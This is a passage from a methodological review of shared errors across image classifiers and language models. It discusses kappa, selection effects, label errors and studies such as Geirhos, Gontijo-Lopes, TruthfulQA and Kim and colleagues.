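of the items on the list, although it fails on only 9.8% of the whole test. A report that "two thirds of the failures transferred" would be accurate, but it would reveal no connection between the two models beyond the difficulty of the items. If the researchers keep only the failures that the first two models share, a third model fails on about 80% of them. Each round of confirmation makes the collection harder, so the later rounds are weaker evidence than they look.

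The same selection can make a new model look better than it is. The second model gets 34% of the listed items right, while the first got none. A developer who tests only on the first model's failures could conclude that the new model has fixed a third of them, even though the two models are equally accurate overall.

Kappa can't measure whether models fail together more than chance if researchers compute it only on the list of the first model's failures. The first model's accuracy there is zero by construction, so c_obs and c_exp both equal the second model's failure rate. Kappa is then zero however many failures transfer, or undefined if all of them do.

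The transfer rate can also depend on the direction in which it is measured. In Knight and Leveson's data, one Virginia program failed 323 times and one Irvine program failed 936 times. The Irvine program failed every time the Virginia program did, so the transfer rate is 100% from the Virginia program to the Irvine program and 35% in the other direction. Kappa for the pair is about 0.51 in either direction. It cannot reach 1 when two models have different failure rates, even if one model fails every time the other does.

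The simplest remedy is to run both models on the full set from which the failures came and report the second model's overall failure rate beside its rate on the listed failures. A stricter one is to estimate each item's difficulty from other models, then compare the second model's results on the listed failures with its results on equally hard items that the first model got right. But if those other models all learned from photographs of cows in pastures, a cow on a beach will count as a hard item, and adjusting for difficulty will remove the effect of the data that the researchers want to find.

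### Wrong labels

An item with a wrong test label acts like an extremely hard item. Suppose that 3% of labels are wrong, that two models each truly fail on 5% of the other items, independently of each other, and that neither model ever gives the mistaken label. The models then appear to fail together on about 3.2% of items, and kappa is 0.36 even though their real errors are unrelated.

Label errors inflate kappa more when models are more accurate. If the true failure rate falls from 5% to 1%, kappa rises to 0.75, because wrong labels now account for most of the apparent failures. Goel and colleagues report that more accurate language models make more similar errors, and any such trend therefore needs a check for label errors.

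Checking whether models give the same wrong answer does not correct for wrong labels. Models that recognise the object will tend to give the same correct answer and be marked wrong, which raises their measured agreement on errors. CAPA is also affected. Its observed agreement needs no labels, but its correction for chance uses the probability that each model gives to the labelled answer. Wrong labels make accurate models look less accurate, which lowers the agreement expected by chance and so raises the score.

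In the programming experiments, the reference program serves the same role as the labels. If Knight and Leveson's gold program had been wrong on some test, nearly all the correct programs would have appeared to fail together. No more than eight of the 27 programs failed on any one test, so this is unlikely to explain their result. Ron and colleagues found a less clear-cut case, in which the specification didn't say how programs should compare certain angles. The two natural methods give different results when an angle is very close to the threshold. Programs that used a different method from the reference program were counted as failing in those cases, though one could equally blame the specification.

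Checking every label in a large test takes a lot of work, so researchers can sensibly start with the items that many good models fail with the same answer. They can correct any wrong labels among them and calculate the overlap again. They should also check a sample of the other items, because correcting only the shared failures would lower the measured overlap while leaving other label errors in place.

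### Very high and very low accuracy

When both models are nearly perfect, kappa depends on a few items. Two models with 99% accuracy on 1,000 items make ten errors each. If they share none, kappa is −0.01. One shared error raises it to 0.09 and two raise it to 0.19, so a single ambiguous photograph can noticeably change the result. The formula gives 0/0 if both models are perfect or both are always wrong, although Goel and colleagues assign the second case a kappa of 1.

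When two models mostly guess, their failures depend largely on luck, so kappa will be close to zero even if both are guessing for the same reason, such as a topic missing from their training data. Geirhos and colleagues therefore advise testing models on items where their accuracy is neither perfect nor at chance level.

Simulating pairs of unrelated models shows how far kappa strays from zero by chance in a test of a given size, which guards against reading too much into a small sample. A kappa outside the simulated range shows that the failures are not independent. However, the simulation assumes that each model is equally likely to fail on every item, and differences in difficulty between items can produce such a kappa on their own.

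## Shared errors among image classifiers

Most of the evidence on shared errors comes from image classifiers, because many groups have trained networks on ImageNet and tested them on the same 50,000 photographs. Between 2019 and 2021, several comparisons found that these networks misclassify largely the same photographs even when their designs differ. It is harder to work out how much of this overlap comes from the training data.

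### The first comparisons

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) investigated why ImageNet remained a reliable test after years of reuse. They compared all 2,145 pairs of 66 classifiers, from the early AlexNet to later networks such as ResNet and DenseNet. On average, the two networks in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of the photographs, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. These averages give an error consistency (kappa) of about 0.6. Mania and colleagues attributed the similarity to designers' common experience and standard practices. They did not test this explanation, and the networks also shared ImageNet's photographs and labels.

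A year later, Geirhos and colleagues applied their new measure of error consistency to altered images, such as line drawings and silhouettes. The most consistent pair, at 0.79, was DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which belong to different families and have 121 and 18 layers. They also tested CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system that passes signals through the same layers repeatedly. Its consistency with an ordinary ResNet-50 was 0.71 on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

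Error consistency averaged 0.33 between two people, but only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50. If the networks failed together only because some pictures are hard to make out, people should have trouble with the same pictures, and here they mostly didn't. So the difficulty of an image depends on who or what is classifying it. This comparison can't settle whether data or architecture matters more, since people differ from networks in both. The gap has not closed since. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted images for networks trained on web-scale data, reports consistencies between networks and people of 0.15 to 0.45.

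### Changing one ingredient at a time

In *Trivial or Impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) trained their own networks so that they could control how they differed. Starting from a ResNet-18, they changed the optimiser, the batch size, the learning rate, the starting weights or the order of the photographs, usually one at a time. In one condition, the only differences were small random variations introduced by the graphics processors. In another, they replaced the ResNet-18 with a DenseNet-121. Error consistency stayed around 0.7 in all conditions.

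The runs that differ only through hardware randomness give the same-architecture kappa for comparison. A DenseNet and a ResNet agree about as much as two ResNets do, so the difference between the two designs has little effect on which photographs they misclassify.

Meding and colleagues also trained two networks with different architectures on separate halves of ImageNet. The networks' errors were again highly consistent, so networks can share failures without training on the same photographs. But both halves come from one collection, with the same kinds of photographs and the same labelling. The architectures also differed only modestly, since both are convolutional. The experiment therefore can't show whether data or architecture contributes more to shared errors.

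Meding and colleagues compared 13 of the ResNet-18 variants on individual photographs. They called a photograph "trivial" if all 13 networks classified it correctly and "impossible" if all 13 got it wrong. Of the photographs, 48.2% were trivial and 14.3% were impossible. If all photographs were equally hard and errors were independent, 13 networks with 69% accuracy would all be right on less than 1% of them and would almost never all be wrong.

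They then compared 11 networks chosen to be as different as possible, including a transformer, a recurrent network and a highly compressed one. Of the photographs, 46.0% were trivial, meaning that at least 10 of the networks classified them correctly, and 11.5% were impossible, meaning that at least 10 got them wrong.

Three of the 11 networks had also learned from unusual data. OpenAI's CLIP learned from 400 million images with text, another network from 940 million images, and a third from ImageNet photographs restyled to look like paintings. By definition, at most one of the 11 networks classifies an impossible photograph correctly, so at least two of these three misclassify each one. The failures therefore persist across large changes in both data and architecture, which suggests that the problem lies in the test photographs and their labels, or in something that all these training collections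 lack.

Wrong labels partly explain the shared errors. Meding and colleagues cite an estimate that about 6% of the test labels are wrong, but they found that label errors made the pattern stronger without causing it. They also showed people pairs of photographs, one trivial and one impossible, and asked which was easier for a network to classify. People chose correctly 81% of the time.

In a second experiment, people judged whether each photograph had a main category and whether it showed its objects in an unusual way. Average network accuracy was 64% on photographs with a clear main category and 37% on those without one. It was 61% for ordinary views and 34% for very odd ones. A photograph without a main category may be a bad test item. Errors on odd views are better candidates for a data cause, because such views are presumably rare in the training photographs. Testing this would require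 adding more of them and retraining the networks.

Networks can also share errors because some classes are hard to distinguish. Meding and colleagues made an artificial dataset of random noise in which the classes differed only in noise strength. Neighbouring classes became harder to tell apart as the noise grew stronger, and the networks' errors were again highly consistent.

*Ten Architectures, One Error* gives the same kind of explanation for the pixels that all ten of its models misclassified. Three of those models were not neural networks, which counts against any cause specific to neural networks. In one set of runs, 83% of the wrong answers on those pixels mistook class 8 for class 15. The paper concludes that the two classes look too similar in the recorded wavelengths. That is plausible, but every run used the same training areas, which may also have lacked some variety of class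 8.

### Removing the photographs on which networks agree

Meding and colleagues tested whether trivial and impossible photographs cause the high consistency by removing them from the test. Consistency fell sharply, in many cases to nearly zero. They concluded that the networks do make different decisions, and that the removed photographs had been hiding the effects of the networks' designs.

Some of this fall was inevitable. Suppose two networks each get 70 of 100 photographs right. Both are right on 60, both are wrong on 20, and each is the only one right on another 10. Kappa is 0.52. If we remove every photograph on which the two networks agree, only the 20 disagreements remain and kappa is −1. The same would happen to any two equally accurate networks that disagree at all, however similar they are.

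The general rule is easiest to see by writing kappa as

κ = 1 − d/e

where d is the share of photographs on which two networks disagree and e is the share expected by chance. Removing a share r of the photographs, all of them ones on which the networks agree, divides d by 1 − r. It can't raise e by more than that factor, so kappa can fall but never rise.

Meding and colleagues argue that the fall isn't trivial, because two networks can still agree on a photograph where a third differs. That is true, and the result is much less constrained with 11 or 13 networks than with two, but a low value still doesn't show that the designs matter.

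In a hypothetical case, 13 runs of a single design all get the same 48.2% of photographs right and the same 14.3% wrong. On each remaining photograph, every run has an independent 56% chance of being right, which gives the 69% accuracy that Meding and colleagues observed. Kappa is then about 0.57 over the whole test, and zero once the photographs that all runs get right or all get wrong are removed. The remaining disagreements are due to chance, since the runs share a design. To attribute such disagreements to differences in design, one would have to show that reruns of one design still agree on the remaining photographs while different designs don't.

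However, the same calculation partly supports Meding and colleagues' main claim. Trivial and impossible photographs alone can produce a kappa of 0.57, most of the 0.7 they measured. But "impossible" only means that all the networks fail on a photograph, so the label doesn't explain why they fail.

A better procedure is to choose the hard cases with one group of networks and test them on another. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) did this with 40 ImageNet classifiers from 40 architecture families, including convolutional networks, transformers and hybrids. Li pasted objects from eight categories onto eight kinds of background. There are 40,320 ways to give each category a different kind of background. Li used half of the classifiers to find the hardest of these pairings and tested the other half on it.

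On new photographs, the 14 test classifiers that generally did well on pasted objects had an average accuracy of 50.3% on random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest pairing. Most of the difference came from aeroplanes in front of buildings and trucks on the sea. For the classifiers used to choose the pairing, a building behind an aeroplane lowered accuracy by 51 percentage points compared with a plain grey background, while clouds lowered it by 4.

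This resembles the example of the cow on the beach, and is good evidence of failure transfer because the choice involved neither the test classifiers nor the new photographs. An obvious explanation is that photographers usually photograph aeroplanes against the sky, but Li used ready-made networks, so the result can't separate the effect of the training photographs from that of anything else the networks share. Backgrounds also differ in how much they affect recognition. Plain sky hardly reduced the recognition of trucks, although trucks don't normally appear against it.

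### A change of data against changes of architecture

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) compared the effects of data and architecture more directly in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They suspected that networks agree because a dataset offers certain shortcuts, and any network flexible enough to use them ends up with similar rules. If so, changing the dataset should reduce agreement more than swapping one flexible architecture for another. A network whose architecture can't use the same shortcuts should also agree less with the others, even if it learns from the same data.

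They tested both predictions on five sets of altered images. The table gives the error consistency between an ordinary ResNet-50 and four other networks. VGG-16 is another convolutional network, and ViT-S is a vision transformer. BagNet-9 adds up evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a deliberate limit that prevents it from using an object's overall shape. The remaining network is a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, in which the style of a painting replaces each photograph's texture.

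| Compared with ResNet-50 | Sketch | Stylized | Edge | Silhouette | Cue conflict | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| ResNet-50, stylized training data | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| ViT-S | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| BagNet-9 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.28 |

On all five sets, the ordinary ResNet-50 agrees more with VGG-16 than with a ResNet-50 trained on stylized images. It also agrees more with the transformer than with the stylized-image model, though the gap is only 0.01 for silhouettes. Based on these three rows alone, the training data seem to matter more than the architecture.

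BagNet-9 is an exception to this pattern. It learned from the same photographs as the ordinary ResNet-50, but on sketches and silhouettes it agrees with that network less than the stylized network does. Its average agreement is also slightly lower. So a large enough change of architecture can alter the errors as much as a large change of data. This fits the explanation Geirhos and colleagues proposed, but it means a network's errors depend on its architecture as well as its data, as in the stars and moons example.

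What counts as a large change is partly a matter of choice. Stylized-ImageNet drastically alters the data to make texture useless as a clue, whereas VGG-16 is fairly similar to ResNet-50. Comparing the two is therefore little help in judging milder changes to the data, such as adding photographs of cows on beaches. The transformer differs more from ResNet-50 than VGG-16 does, and it agrees less with ResNet-50 on every set.

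Some of the low values may also be due to differences in accuracy, which limit how high kappa can be. For instance, if two models have accuracies of 40% and 80%, their kappa can't exceed 0.29. The network trained on stylized images is presumably much more accurate than the ordinary one on stylized test images, which may partly explain the value of 0.09. BagNet-9 may have low accuracy on silhouettes, because small patches of them contain little information.

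The edge and silhouette sets contain only 160 images each, which gives kappa a standard error of roughly 0.06 to 0.08. The gap between 0.71 and 0.67 for silhouettes could easily be due to chance, but the gap between 0.67 and 0.14 is too large to be chance. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) is about this kind of uncertainty. The table also lacks a rerun of the ordinary ResNet-50 with new starting weights for comparison.

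### Networks of similar accuracy

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, included such a rerun. They collected 82 networks and kept accuracy nearly constant by basing their main comparisons on the 50 with an ImageNet accuracy between 74% and 78%. Each comparison pairs a network with the same base ResNet-50 and counts the photographs that only one of the two gets right. The table groups the 50 networks by how they differ from the base network. Its last column converts the counts to kappa, taking the base network's accuracy as 76.2%.

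| Change from the base ResNet-50 | Networks | Only one network right | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| New starting weights | 1 | 8.5% | 0.77 |
| Training settings (hyperparameters) | 26 | 8.5–11.3% | 0.70–0.77 |
| Architecture | 17 | 10.3–14.7% | 0.60–0.71 |
| Objective | 2 | 12.5–12.8% | 0.65–0.66 |
| Dataset, with labels as before | 1 | 12.5% | 0.65 |
| Dataset and objective | 3 | 16.9–23.0% | 0.37–0.54 |

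Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues put the last two rows in one group, called "dataset", and report that errors diverge least after a restart, and increasingly with changes to hyperparameters, architecture, objective and dataset. This order does not clearly show that data has the strongest influence, because the three networks that diverge most were trained with both a different dataset and a different objective, as Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues note. These networks are versions of CLIP and ALIGN, which learned to match images with text from the web instead of predicting labels.

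Only one network in this accuracy range combines a new dataset with the usual kind of objective. It is a transformer trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. It diverges by 12.5%, which is within the range for networks that differ only in architecture. Another transformer, trained on ordinary ImageNet, diverges more, at 14.7%. But the two datasets may be too similar for this comparison to show much about the effect of data.

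Networks outside the accuracy range give a little more evidence about the effect of data. BiT-1k, a large ResNet, was trained on the labels of JFT, a much larger dataset than ImageNet, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Its kappa with the base network is about 0.51, compared with about 0.66 for EfficientNet-B3, which was trained only on ImageNet and is two percentage points less accurate. Both networks were trained to predict labels, so the gap suggests that the data have an effect separate from that of the training objective, although the networks also differ in architecture and size.

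The kinds of photographs involved also suggest a data cause. One version of CLIP did better than the base network on human-made objects and worse on nature. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found no such pattern when only the architecture changed, and they suspected CLIP's data. The pattern reappeared when they compared CLIP with SimCLR, which has a similar objective but learned from ImageNet, so the objective is a less likely explanation.

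Some of the CLIP and ALIGN networks never trained on ImageNet's labels and chose among the names of the classes instead. When the researchers fitted a final layer of the larger CLIP network to those labels, its kappa with the base network rose from about 0.41 to 0.48. Some of the original disagreement therefore came from how ImageNet uses its labels, which is a property of the data but has little to do with what the photographs show.

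Data alone does not explain CLIP's unusual behaviour, because architecture also matters. Geirhos and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's method did very badly on distorted images, while the transformer version came close to human performance. They found that the effect of the training objective depended on the architecture.

### Flexible and constrained architectures

These figures also show that a rerun of the base ResNet-50 with new starting weights misclassifies about 82% of the photographs that the original gets wrong. The most divergent architecture in the table, a vision transformer, misses about 73% of them, and ALIGN misses 53%. Because shared failures are so common, a single photograph that the transformer also misses is weak evidence about the cause of the failure. Over many photographs, the gap between 82% and 73% suggests that switching to the transformer removes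 only about one in nine of the failures that would recur in a rerun.

For flexible architectures like these, the comparisons are fairly strong evidence that most shared failures do not depend on the features that distinguish one architecture from another. This makes a cause in the data more likely, but also a cause in the objective or the test. ALIGN and the base network differ in data, objective and architecture, yet they fail together on about 12.7% of photographs, compared with 5.8% if their errors were independent. Wrong labels could explain part of this overlap. If 6% of labels were wrong, the test counted both networks as wrong on all of those photographs, and their other errors were independent, the expected overlap would be about 9.5%.

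Jiang and colleagues found a link between common features and shared errors, which suggests one reason why flexible networks converge. They defined each network's features as the main directions of variation in its last layer, and matched features between networks by how strongly they correlated. They counted an error as shared when networks gave the same wrong answer on the same image. Shared errors often made up more than 35% of a network's mistakes, compared with about 2% expected by chance.

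The link remains a correlation, however, because Jiang and colleagues did not add or remove a feature to see whether the errors followed.

A constrained architecture may be unable to learn a rule that the training data taught another network. If BagNet-9, which classifies images from small patches, doesn't share a failure with ResNet-50, the data may therefore still be a cause. If both networks label the cow on the beach "seashore", BagNet-9 must have reached that answer from small patches, such as bits of sand and water, so a network can make the mistake without using the overall layout of the scene. ResNet-50 could still have reached the same answer in another way, but researchers would have a specific pattern to remove from the training photographs before retraining both networks.

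## Shared errors among language models

Large language models usually cost too much for researchers to train their own and vary one factor at a time, as they can with image classifiers. Most of the evidence therefore comes from models that companies and hobbyists have released. These models differ in data, architecture and later tuning at the same time, and their makers often disclose little about any of these.

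### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues took their data from two public leaderboards that use multiple-choice exam questions. Hugging Face's leaderboard supplied 349 open models' answers to 12,032 questions. Stanford's HELM leaderboard covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and included commercial models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

When two models on the Hugging Face leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% expected by chance. On HELM, they did so 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Every Hugging Face pair and 97.5% of HELM pairs agreed more often than expected by chance.

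Those chance levels are too low when one wrong answer is especially tempting, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that accurate models may prefer wrong answers that are closer to correct. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a higher baseline. For each pair of models, it uses all the other models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question coincide. A pair whose wrong answers coincide more often than this has something in common that the other models lack. But if every model learned the same falsehood from the same text, the baseline will already include that agreement. The method is therefore better at finding closely related models than at finding a data cause that affects every model.

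Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to see which pairs of models agree most. The regression estimates how much each characteristic adds to agreement when the others stay the same. The last row of the table combines three of its coefficients, one for each model's accuracy and one for the two accuracies together.

| Pair of models | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing listed below in common, average accuracy | 0.398 | 0.602 |
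| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 |
| Same architecture | +0.076 | no data |
| Both one standard deviation above average accuracy | +0.050 | +0.136 |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, when two average models from different companies and with different architectures both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 40% of the time, three times the chance level. Whether this means architecture matters only a little depends on how "same architecture" is defined here.

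### What "same architecture" records

The label is the name of the software class that loads the model, such as "LlamaForCausalLM". A few examples from the list show that it doesn't reliably indicate a model's structure or history.

| Two models on the list | Label | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Nvidia's Nemotron version of it | Same | Same base model |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Falcon3 10B, from an institute in Abu Dhabi | Same | Different developers |
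| InternLM2.5 20B and a copy converted to Llama's format | Different | Same base model |

Much of the list consists of models that other people made by fine-tuning or merging a few base models, mainly Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2. Two models with the same label therefore often share a base model and its training text. The coefficient of 0.076 combines the effects of shared architecture, shared data and inherited weights. A cleaner estimate would use only pairs with the same label but separately trained base models.

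Models with different architecture labels can have similar structures. Two fine-tuned versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 are labeled as Mistral, another company's design, which suggests that the two designs are similar enough for people to convert weights from one format to the other. Nearly all the models on the list are transformers, so the regression compares small variations on one design and can't show how much of the remaining 40% comes from the transformer design itself.

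The company variable has a similar weakness. Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Llama count as models from different companies, although Nemotron is a version of Llama. Some of the agreement between models from different companies may therefore exist because one was derived from the other.

### Stronger models make more similar errors

In both sets of results, agreement is highest when both models are accurate, but the results differ for weaker models. On HELM, two models that are each one standard deviation below average accuracy agree about 8 percentage points less than an average pair. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, such a pair agrees almost exactly as much as an average one, and the lowest predicted agreement is between a strong model and a weak one. The leaderboard pattern looks partly like an effect of similar ability.

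Goel and colleagues also found that similarity rose with accuracy on two collections of hard questions, using CAPA, their chance-adjusted measure of similarity. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group, which excluded many comparisons between closely related models.

They also tested whether question difficulty could explain the trend. Similarity was about the same at every level of difficulty, with a slight increase for the hardest questions, so they concluded that difficulty is not an important confounder. But their check averaged over all five groups. Testing for the upward trend within each level of difficulty would have been more direct, because the questions that strong models still get wrong are an unusual selection and probably include many of the mislabeled ones.

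The trend was steeper for instruction-tuned models, which are trained further on examples of requests and good responses. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may have used similar examples. That would be a data cause, but it would lie in a comparatively small set of examples that developers could replace, rather than in the vast body of web text. In a small comparison, they also found that a model without attention resembled its own developer's transformer more than those of two other developers.

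### Questions that every model fails

Measures that compare two models at a time can't show how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three models each fail on half of all questions, and every pair fails independently. If all three are independent, they fail together on one question in eight. If the third model instead fails exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, every pair is still independent, but all three fail together on one question in four. If the third fails exactly when only one of the first two fails, they never all fail together.

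*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured joint failure among 67 language models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The gap grew with the number of language models compared, and Chen attributes it to a small set of problems that they all get wrong.

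A gap shared by all the models' training data could create such a set of problems, but so could wrong reference answers or a faulty automatic grader. The best of the 67 models scored only 83.6%, which is surprisingly low for leading 2026 models on school competition problems. It would be worth checking the 17 problems by hand before looking for a cause in the models.

The format of the test also affects how many shared failures it finds. Chen gave models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without multiple-choice options. Every model failed ten of the questions without the options, but at least one model answered each question correctly with them. Guessing probably explains much of the difference. If 50 models each guess among four options, the chance that all of them are wrong is less than one in a million. A multiple-choice test could therefore miss a gap in knowledge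 that all the models share.

Free-form answers are harder to grade, and Chen used a panel of five language models to judge them. A judge that shares an error with the model it is grading will accept the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues observed this on their leaderboards, where a judge model overrated models less accurate than itself because it counted shared mistakes as correct. Using models to grade models can therefore hide the most widely shared failures.

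### When a shared truth produces the correlation

For numerical answers, researchers often subtract the true value from each model's answer and correlate the resulting errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) did this with forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which each estimated the probability of "yes" for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 between pairs of models, and Spiro concluded that the three behave like a single forecaster with some noise.

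These correlations are less telling than they look, because the same outcome enters both errors. Suppose two forecasts have the same variance, Var(p), and are unrelated to each other and to the outcome o. Their errors still correlate at

corr(e₁, e₂) = Var(o) / (Var(o) + Var(p))

If half the questions resolve as yes, Var(o) is 0.25. Two programs that print random numbers between 0 and 1 have a Var(p) of 1/12, so their errors correlate at 0.75. The real models forecast much better than these programs, so the formula doesn't describe them exactly, but it shows that a correlation near 0.77 can arise without a shared flaw.

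A better approach would be to analyse questions that resolved yes separately from those that resolved no. The outcome is constant within each group, so any correlation must come from the forecasts. Some correlation would remain because certain outcomes surprised everyone, which is another case of items differing in difficulty.

The models may also have known some of the answers, since they date from 2024 or later and some of the questions resolved as early as 2019. Spiro flagged 27.1% of the questions as probably leaked because all three models gave the right answer with more than 95% confidence. Without those questions, the mean correlation was 0.78, almost unchanged. This rule can't catch answers that leaked to only one or two of the models.

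The average errors are better evidence of a shared tendency. All three models overestimated the probability of yes by 7 to 14 percentage points. Spiro mentions overlapping training text, similar training on human feedback and the shared transformer design as possible reasons for the similarity, but does not try to separate them.

Elsewhere in the paper, Spiro does favour the training data as the explanation. Before the release of ChatGPT, the models' average errors in five subject areas had a correlation of 0.87 with those of human forecasters, which suggested that the models had inherited human biases from text. But the correlation rests on only five points, and both sets of errors are again measured against the same outcomes.

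Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) dealt with this problem more carefully in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They asked 15 open models 529 questions that called for rough estimates of quantities, and measured errors in powers of ten. Each model answered each question about 350 times, so its average error on a question contains little random noise. These averages correlated at 0.83 between models.

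All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which by itself makes their errors correlate. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed that trend, the errors still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69, depending on the method, which is stronger evidence that the models share errors on particular questions. An audit flagged 5.5% of the official answers as possibly wrong, but excluding those questions changed the average error by only about 5%, so a faulty answer key is unlikely to be the main source of error.

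Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that similar training text and the way people wrote the questions could each have produced the correlations, and they don't claim to know which did. Unlike Kim and colleagues, they found no clear sign that models of the same family were more alike than others. With only 15 models, they may have had too few related pairs to detect a family effect.

### From transfer to the training text

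Other researchers have drawn the stronger conclusion. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), an early and influential example, tested models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception or superstition. The best model answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people, and larger models in a family generally did worse than smaller ones. Lin and colleagues designed the questions to elicit what they called imitative falsehoods, false answers that a model gives because they are common in its training text.

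The TruthfulQA questions had a selection problem. Lin and colleagues wrote many of them with the help of GPT-3 and discarded most of those it reliably answered correctly, so the remaining questions might have exploited some quirk of GPT-3. Lin and colleagues replied that models from other families also did badly, including GPT-J, which had learned from similar text. They argued that a falsehood learned from text should transfer to other models, whereas a quirk would be less likely to do so.

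In the earlier Bayesian example's terms, this result makes a cause peculiar to GPT-3 less likely. It is much weaker evidence about whether the cause is the training text or the design the models share, because GPT-J is also a transformer trained to predict the next word and uses essentially the same tokenizer as GPT-2.

In a more informative check, Lin and colleagues made small changes to the questions to turn them into ordinary trivia without a popular misconception. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these. A general weakness in handling that form of question would presumably have affected both sets, so the contrast suggests that the content of the questions matters. A model can hardly have learned a particular superstition from anything but text.

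Even so, the text may be only part of the cause. A model trained to predict the next word does well by repeating whatever people usually write, true or false. A model trained on the same text with an objective that penalised false statements might learn the superstition without endorsing it. Changing either the text or the objective could remove the failure, as either change did in the example of the stars and moons. Nobody tested this by retraining the models in *TruthfulQA*.

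In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Fukui (2026) asked four models ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems, such as whether people write the script from right to left. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, and their accuracy ranged from 74.5% to 81.5%. All four were wrong on 172 of the 3,000 questions, compared with about five or six if their errors had been independent.

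The models also leaned in similar directions across the ten kinds of question, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.98. Fukui argues that because the four models come from competing companies and have different architectures, the bias must come from the web text they all learned from. On this account, that text reflects centuries of empire, when outsiders wrote most descriptions of minority scripts.

Many of the 172 errors may be mistakes in the answer key. Seventy-five of them concern whether a script is "used for religion", and in each case the models answered "yes" where the key says "no". The key lists the Mongolian and Manchu scripts as not primarily religious, but Buddhists copied scriptures in both, so "yes" is a reasonable answer to the question as worded. Fukui accepts that other experts could have coded these scripts differently. He repeated the analysis without the religion question,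 and the correlations remained high.

But the remaining questions have similar problems. According to the key, neither the Arabic script nor Japanese hiragana uses diacritics, but Arabic has optional marks for short vowels, and hiragana uses two small strokes to turn "ka" into "ga". If the key is stricter than the wording of a question, every competent model will seem to be biased in the same direction on it. The high correlations were also calculated from ten data points. When Fukui compared the models' accuracy across the 300 scripts, the correlations were only 0.37 to 0.58.

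The yes-or-no format adds to the apparent agreement, because models that are both wrong must give the same wrong answer. A model that answers yes whenever it knows little about a script will also be wrong about religion for every obscure script marked no in the answer key. Four models with this tendency would produce many unanimous errors. They might have learned it from web text, or later, when their developers trained them to give helpful answers.

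The four models share much more than web text. The table lists some of the shared components and conditions that could lead separately built language models to the same errors.

| What the models share | How it could cause shared errors |
|---|---|
| Transformer design | The same rules are easy or hard for all of them to learn |
| Next-word prediction | Repeating a common falsehood lowers the loss |
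| Tokenizers | Rare characters break into the same uninformative pieces |
| Training on human preferences | Raters may prefer a confident answer to an admission of ignorance |
| Examples written by another model | That model's mistakes reach all its students |
| Prompts, answer format and answer key | The same wording misleads them, or the same key marks them wrong |

Shared tokenizers and test conditions are easy to overlook as possible causes of shared errors. Fukui found that the tokenizers of GPT-4o and Microsoft's Phi-4 ranked 45 scripts identically by how efficiently they encode them, which he attributes to a shared vocabulary. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) examined which questions models get right or wrong together. When all the questions in a run used the same random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt, a single model's results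 showed patterns that vanished when it answered each question independently. Across 24 models, the largest pattern apart from overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, though it came mainly from one small model.

*TruthfulQA* and the writing-systems study both treat overlap as evidence about data. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) instead attributes imperfect overlap to differences in architecture and training. It tested five models on 500 practical calculation problems and found that their results correlated at 0.38 to 0.65. But without repeated runs of a single model for comparison, it is unclear how much of the difference between models is just run-to-run variation.

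### Relatives that look independent

All these arguments assume that the models were developed separately, which is often hard to verify. On HELM, Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Those questions made up about 22% of the test, or roughly 3,100 questions, so the two models gave different wrong answers on only about four. By comparison, two Llama models known to be related agreed on 97% of the questions they both got wrong.

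Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models. One could be a version of the other, both could come from an unannounced common source, or the leaderboard could have recorded one model's answers under both names. In each case, treating them as independent models from two companies would mean counting the same evidence twice.

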